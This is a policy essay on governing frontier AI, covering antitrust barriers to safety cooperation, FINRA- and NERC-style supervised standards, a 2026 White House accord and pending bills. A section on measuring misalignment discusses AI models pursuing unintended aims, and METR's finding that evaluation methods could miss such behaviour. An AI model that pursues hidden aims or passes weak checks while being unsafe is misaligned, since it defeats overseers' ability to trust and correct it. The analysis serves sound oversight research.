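The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and breaking it can be a crime. Suppose three AI developers agree to test every new model for two months before releasing it. Although they may only want to be safe, a prosecutor could see the agreement as a cartel, because customers will wait longer for better products and none of the three will have to worry that another will release first.

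In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risks, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from trying them. This fear can deter them even if no case follows, according to an article in Lawfare. Meanwhile, each developer may think itself more careful than its rivals and conclude that it should keep developing AI.

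In July 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, were investigating deals and collaborations between AI companies. Wheeler and Levin supported the investigations. They also wanted the agencies to announce that cooperation on safety was "not only allowed, but also expected", as long as it did not affect "prices, output, or competitive intensity".

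They quote *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.*, in which the Supreme Court warned that fear of criminal punishment could deter businesses from useful conduct. The case supports their argument less than it seems to, because the Court was explaining why a criminal conviction requires proof of intent and gave safety agreements no special protection from civil suits.

Wheeler and Levin take their main precedents from cybersecurity. After legislation stalled in Congress, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636 in 2013, which called for voluntary partnerships between government and industry to define security standards. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said in a joint statement that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cyber threat information among companies. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and quite different from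 prices or business plans. Wheeler and Levin say the same is true of AI, and suggest another executive order or joint statement.

AI developers could share some safety information without discussing business. For example, they could warn one another about a method for tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions, which is much like a description of a computer virus. Sharing release dates and training plans is harder, because they matter for safety but are also business plans. A standard that delays unsafe models also affects output, at least for a while, so Wheeler and Levin's condition would rule out some useful standards if the agencies applied it literally.

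Both precedents also allowed companies to cooperate without requiring them to do anything. The executive order led to the voluntary NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The 2014 statement was not binding even on the agencies that issued it. An AI version might get rivals to cooperate, but it would not provide the enforcement that Wheeler and Levin say a voluntary code lacks.

A regulator's approval could help with both problems. A company that follows a government rule is generally not conspiring with its rivals, even if they helped draft the rule. The approval step in Wheeler's 2023 plan might protect companies better than a statement from the antitrust agencies, and it would also make the standard enforceable. The 2024 article does not make this connection.

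### The fight over an exemption

By 2026 some AI companies wanted more than a statement, and had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The administration's term "moat-digging" echoes Wheeler's complaint about licences. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

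By then, a lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A joint statement like the one from 2014 would not have prevented such a suit, because it does not bind private plaintiffs or the courts.

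Antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp distinguishes a mere agreement to slow down from a genuine safety standard. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), he argues that courts have generally not supported agreements that simply restrain innovation. Companies cannot be trusted to choose the best pace for society, he writes, because they will choose the most profitable one. But courts usually accept reasonable standard-setting. He cites a case in which a court upheld a private body's standards for commercial refrigerators. To win, a challenger had to show discrimination against its products or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Members of such a body may even agree not to use a product it has found unsafe.

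That supports the first part of Wheeler and Levin's plan, and Hovenkamp's examples of abuse support the second part, supervision. In one, makers of steel electrical conduit got their members to vote down plastic conduit at a fire-safety organisation, regardless of its merits. In another, competitors used false statements to get an engineering society to disapprove a rival's valve. A safety standard can keep out a competitor just as a licence can, and a regulator that reviews the draft has a chance to notice this.

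Hovenkamp is less keen on government than Wheeler. He thinks legislation is too political and too slow for AI, and prefers private standards or a mixture of public and private ones. Private standards are seriously limited for a weakest-link problem because a private body can discipline its own members but cannot compel a company that stays out, unless government gives it that power.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Their charge does not really apply to Wheeler and Levin, who asked for guidance within existing law and ruled out agreements that affect output, which would include a coordinated slowdown. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies already have more room to work together than the debate suggests (*4 Paths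 To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

US senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. This was probably the proposal from Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. There is no sign that it has become law.

The guidance that Wheeler and Levin wanted has not arrived either. The FTC and the Justice Department have withdrawn their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on whether to issue new ones, according to a submission from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities needs special protection or is ordinary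 safety cooperation.

### The G7 offer

Wheeler spent much of 2026 assessing other people's plans for AI. In February he noted that more than 300 AI bills were before Congress and about 1,200 were before state legislatures (*Governing the AI transition*). He thought passing laws during a technological change was risky but important. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he objected that the Trump administration's framework left accountability voluntary and did not address who would write the rules.

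The companies made their own offer in June, when their leaders met the G7 heads of government at Evian, France. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to "splinter" into separate approaches. Wheeler thought the offer self-serving but useful. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he advised governments to accept it only if they and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable.

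Wheeler also wanted the standards to cover companies' behaviour. AI companies already cooperate on technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which specifies how models connect to outside tools. He argues that a body that did only this kind of work would solve the companies' problems while giving governments "cover to appear to be doing something". His examples of behavioural standards are access to computing power, connections for application developers, and audits of how companies behave. These mostly concern competition, whereas the 2024 article was about keeping AI safe. A company could open its systems to every developer and still test them badly.

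Wheeler's two historical precedents need some correction. He writes that the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to set standards on money laundering and terrorist financing, but the task force took on terrorist financing only in 2001. He also writes that G7 leaders created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision after the 2008 financial crisis, but the central bank governors of a larger group of countries, the G10, set it up in 1974. After the 2008 crisis, the committee issued Basel III, a new set of rules on bank capital.

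The precedents support his point about enforcement. National regulators apply the Basel rules to banks, and countries that ignore the task force can be blacklisted, which makes international finance harder for them. But governments run the task force, and central banks and supervisors make up the Basel Committee. Banks can comment on the Basel rules but do not write them. Both bodies are therefore closer to ordinary regulation than to the process Wheeler wants, in which industry and civil society help write the standards.

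### The "morally binding" accord

In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026), Wheeler reviewed efforts to regulate the most advanced AI and argued for making sure AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. On September 29, President Trump and technology executives signed an AI safety accord at the White House. Singh (2026) reports in *Trump, tech executives sign 'morally binding' AI document* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution in a way".

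The document is much shorter than a constitution, with fewer than 400 words and four substantive points, as AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reported. Signatories agree to maintain "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biological security and chemical threats, and to make sure that their AI systems do not hack other systems "in unintended ways". Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed, and the accord provides for work with outside auditors, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). It sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it. The headline of Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasted the accord with Europe's approach.

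Wheeler responded in October with *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026). He objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define the "scope and scale of their own oversight". Judged by his 2024 proposal, the outside auditors are the accord's most promising part. But auditors need a standard to check against, and "robust" is a vague one. If a company can also decide what its auditors examine, a clean report may show only that the company chose favorable questions.

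The accord may have some legal force. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and it has often done so with promises about privacy. A promise this vague would be harder to police, and Wheeler's plan would at least give a regulator something definite to enforce.

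## Would supervised standards work for AI?

Two American industries already have roughly the kind of regulation that Wheeler and Levin want for AI. Stockbrokers and electricity companies each have a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members while a government agency oversees it. Wheeler and Levin mention these organisations only in passing, but the organisations' records are some of the best evidence on how supervised standards perform.

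### Brokers and the power grid

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) writes conduct rules for US brokers, checks that firms follow them, runs the exams brokers must pass and refers fraud investigations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling Just Yet*. The industry pays for FINRA, but FINRA's board has more representatives of the public than of the industry. The SEC can change or delete any FINRA rule. Firms that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

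The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does similar work for the electricity grid. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a review for the think tank RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe how NERC got its powers. It was created in response to a 1965 power failure that cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States. Its standards were voluntary for decades, and some companies did not fully follow them. Because one careless utility can black out its neighbours, NERC asked for the power to punish violations. Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, and allowed penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

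The industry still drafts the standards through NERC, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them, and both bodies can enforce them. FERC can send a draft back or order NERC to write a standard on a particular problem. It cannot rewrite a draft, so it has less power at this stage than the SEC or the regulator in Wheeler's 2022 plan.

It took forty years after the first blackout to get an enforceable standard, and that standard was not especially strict. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that NERC's cybersecurity standards still did not fully cover the practices a leading standards organisation recommended. NERC's history supports Wheeler's claim that voluntary codes leave gaps, but it also suggests that an industry will write itself fairly lenient rules if the regulator lets it.

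### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

FINRA's dispute with the broker Alpine Securities shows how slow enforcement can be. In 2019 FINRA accused the firm of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. A FINRA panel ruled against Alpine in March 2022, barred it from the industry and ordered it to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution. A year later, FINRA concluded that Alpine had violated a cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times, charging over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. FINRA then tried to expel Alpine through a faster procedure.

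By then Alpine had sued, arguing that FINRA itself was unconstitutional. Alpine reasoned that if FINRA uses government power, the president should appoint its officers, and if it is private, Congress should not have given it so much power. FINRA (2025) described itself to the Supreme Court as a private corporation "carrying on a centuries-old tradition of securities self-regulation".

In November 2024 a federal appeals court gave Alpine a narrow victory. All three judges agreed that FINRA could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, but they split 2–1 on FINRA's broader authority, as Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains. FINRA changed its rules to require that review. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 2, 2025, which left FINRA's structure intact but open to later challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies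 Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's lawsuit on April 23, 2026. She rejected seven of its eight claims and held that the eighth, about the right to a jury trial, belonged directly in an appeals court (Bloomberg Law, *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed*, 2026). Alpine said it would appeal, and no later ruling is known. Other brokers are pursuing similar claims, including two firms that sued in Delaware, also in April (InvestmentNews, *Broker-dealers sue FINRA, claim enforcement powers violate the Constitution*, 2026).

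Howell relied heavily on the SEC's "plenary power" to modify FINRA's rules and how FINRA applies them, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, told the publication that SEC review is "symbolic at best", because the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled. But if Howell's reasoning holds, a private AI standards body would be safest in court when a government agency can overrule it. Wheeler's 2023 plan meets that condition better than the 2024 version because it includes an approval step.

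Under the appeals court's ruling, a private body must wait for the SEC before it expels a broker. A private body overseeing AI probably could not order a company to withdraw a dangerous model on its own authority either, so the agency would need to hold that emergency power itself.

### What RAND found in other industries

Mitch and colleagues compared American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals, health care and payment cards. They say they studied seven regimes, but they list eight. They also reviewed the literature and, in early 2025, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that a regime needs a capable overseer, clear requirements, independent checks and a means of enforcement, and that it works less well if any of these is weak.

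Wheeler and Levin's evidence is most persuasive on independent checks, where their principle "inspect what you expect" seems well supported. The US health department at first relied mainly on health companies' own assessments of how they protected patient records. When it began auditing a sample of the companies, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found some without multifactor authentication.

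Inspection takes staff, though, and the health department at one point had just 60 investigators to oversee more than a million organisations. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch, which should make its job more manageable. But it could still let its rules go out of date, as the Department of Homeland Security did when it went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants. The department's authority to enforce those plants' security standards expired in 2023.

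For AI, Mitch and colleagues sketch four options. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards that a Commerce Department institute would write and enforce. Developers would report serious incidents within 72 hours, and government hackers would test the defences of those with the riskiest models. Fines would start at $100,000. For the worst failures, they would start at $10 million, with perhaps $5 million more for each day the problem continued. The second option would make security a condition of selling AI to the federal government. Under the third, an industry consortium would certify its members. The fourth relies on voluntary cooperation.

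They expect the first option to provide the most security and impose the heaviest burden, but do not recommend it outright. They argue that the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers think AI could become. They don't offer an AI version of the NERC arrangement, even though it is the closest of their cases to Wheeler's model. They do note that an industry consortium would struggle to enforce its standards without powers authorised by government.

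They also found too little public data to say which kind of regime produces the best security. They study how to stop people from stealing, misusing or tampering with AI models, but even perfect protection wouldn't ensure that a model behaves well.

### Measuring misalignment

When the FCC took up network security, engineers already knew many of the precautions a standard should contain, such as replacing factory passwords and fixing known flaws. Engineers have no comparable list for misalignment, in which an AI model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

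In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. If a regulator had made those methods a standard, a dangerous model might pass.

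Writing a standard too early can also do harm. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, cite the international effort in the 1980s to plan computer networking standards. Many governments backed it, but the resulting design was too complicated to be practical and lost to internet protocols that engineers had already tried out. A premature AI safety standard might do more harm than one that nobody adopts, because people could trust it.

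In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy agree that the science of testing advanced models is unsettled, but offer a way to start anyway. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST. The three would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a model's performance on a one-time test, and they would revise the methods regularly. A standard of this kind might require a company to record failures, give outside reviewers access and explain why it thinks a release is safe.

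METR's review provides some support for this. Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The outside reviewers learned something useful even though nobody had a reliable test for misalignment. But a company can follow a sound process and still miss the problem, so meeting such standards should not by itself count as proof that a model is safe.

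### Where the experts work

The people best able to write AI standards mostly work for the companies that would have to follow them. Mueller and Yoo report that private employers pay new AI PhDs as much as $800,000, which few agencies can match. The industry is therefore likely to steer the rules to suit itself, a problem known as capture. A company might recommend a test that its own model passes easily but a smaller rival cannot afford to run.

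Mueller and Yoo reply that lobbyists influence ordinary regulation too. They also think AI companies will check one another, because chip makers, cloud providers and model developers want different things. That helps when their interests conflict, but if a safety test is expensive, they may all want a cheaper one.

Standards bodies usually work by consensus, which does not require everyone to agree. If civil-society members make up 15% of a body and most of them object, the rest can still declare a consensus after trying to meet their concerns. Mueller and Yoo's better suggestion is to require consensus within each group of participants, which would fill the gap on voting in Wheeler's plans. This would also let the companies veto any standard, so it would need to be backed by the threat that the regulator may act alone. Wheeler's 2022 plan includes that threat, but his AI versions do not.

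Nguyen and colleagues worry more about funding. They compare an evaluator funded by AI companies to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the firms they rated. Even FINRA's public majority does not fully reassure them, because the public members may acquire conflicts of interest. They would use only non-industry money to define "safe." The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutes and civil-society groups would carry out the evaluations. This division seems sensible, provided that someone other than the companies will pay for the work of defining "safe."

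### Keeping up with the models

European officials spent over a year drafting their AI Act on the assumption that each AI system would have a particular use. Then ChatGPT came out, and they had to rework the draft to cover models that can be used for many purposes.

Mueller and Yoo's second example is a 2024 California bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The governor vetoed it, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched advanced Western ones with much less training. The bill's critics said its threshold would have been obsolete before the bill took effect. RAND's strictest option uses the same number to define its highest tier of risk, so it has the same weakness.

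A regulator could instead decide which models to cover by testing what they can do, though this requires good tests. Under Wheeler's plan, the engineers who build the models would help write the standards, so the drafters should hear about new developments early. Government approval would still cause delay. The SEC reduces this delay for some FINRA rules by letting them take effect when FINRA files them and suspending them later if necessary. An AI agency could treat urgent revisions to its standards the same way.

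Political change may be harder to manage than technical change. The FCC's 2025 reversal ended a security duty after ten months, and an AI standard that depends on one agency's approval could disappear just as quickly. A statute would be more durable, as the one behind NERC's standards has been.

### Models anyone can download

Wheeler and Simpson's cybersecurity plan relied on having an operator to hold responsible, but an openly released model has no single operator. Its developer cannot recall downloaded copies or see how people use them.

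A standard could still apply when a model is published, because there is usually one identifiable developer at that point. Since users will tamper with the model's safeguards, the standard could require tests of what the model does afterward. Cloud companies that run the model for customers could also have duties, which would cover much ordinary commercial use.

Supervised standards would do little about a foreign developer that ignores them, or someone running a downloaded copy of a model. DeepSeek's model was openly available, and an American regulator could not have made the company test it before release. Wheeler and Levin's weakest-link argument is strongest for deliberate misuse, but there the standards would protect the public only until an open model outside the regulator's reach could be used to do the same harm. That temporary protection could still be worthwhile if it gave others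 time to prepare defences.

### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo would leave the standards voluntary. They argue that this is better than government regulation as it works in practice, without claiming it is ideal. Companies, researchers and civil-society groups would write competing standards, and developers would adopt the ones they found useful. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. A government that had chosen Bluetooth early might have held everyone back. Private standards can also spread across borders without a treaty.

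Government would still have to punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard and stop companies from using standards against competitors. Courts could treat compliance as evidence that a company had taken reasonable care, which would bring the standards close to the duty of care that Wheeler starts from.

The hard question for supervised standards is why a company would adopt one that costs money and mainly benefits other people. The model's proponents acknowledge this problem, citing standards against discrimination as an example. They answer that companies will fear lawsuits, bad publicity and, above all, regulation if they do too little.

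These pressures are real, but NERC's decades of voluntary standards suggest they are often not enough. Wi-Fi is also an easier case for voluntary standards than AI safety, because Wi-Fi and mobile standards need no enforcer and a safety standard does. And if voluntary standards work because of the threat of regulation, somebody has to keep that threat credible. Wheeler and Simpson's 2022 plan does that with a deadline. Mueller and Yoo would have the government monitor the industry and reconsider from time to time, which a company could more easily wait out. Their approach seems best for standards that help AI products work together, and for safety methods still too experimental to enforce.

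### The plans of late 2026

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind followed his G7 offer with a fuller plan on July 14, 2026. According to Nguyen and colleagues, he proposed a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body modeled on FINRA. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required for deploying a model in the United States.

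Of the new plans, this is the closest to Wheeler's, but it leaves a lot undecided, including who pays and whether companies must give the testers full access. It could also protect large companies from competition, as Wheeler feared licensing would, because a newcomer would need approval for each model from a body that its largest competitors might be funding.

The White House issued an executive order on advanced AI at the start of June, a day before OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was also reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In September, however, the White House and the companies agreed to the voluntary accord.

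Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals in Congress, none of them law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Plan | Who writes the standard | Who approves it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler, 2023 | Industry, government and civil society | New agency | Yes |
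| Hassabis | Standards body | Not settled | Voluntary, then required for US deployment |
| White House proposal | FINRA-style body | Probably a federal agency | Not settled |
| September accord | Each company, in effect | Nobody | No |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Nobody | No, but government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Probably the Commerce regulator | Probably the same regulator | Yes |
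| SAFE AI Act | Probably the Commerce regulator | Probably the same regulator | Yes |

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model but would not set a binding standard for developers to meet. Developers might therefore not know in advance what would get a model blocked. Drafting standards with them, as Wheeler proposes, could help. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. That is much closer to the licensing Wheeler opposes, though it would let the regulator act before the public is exposed.

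The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They could see the kind of evidence that Anthropic left out of its public report, without needing the company's permission. The draft would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, which is similar to Wheeler's duty of care. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.
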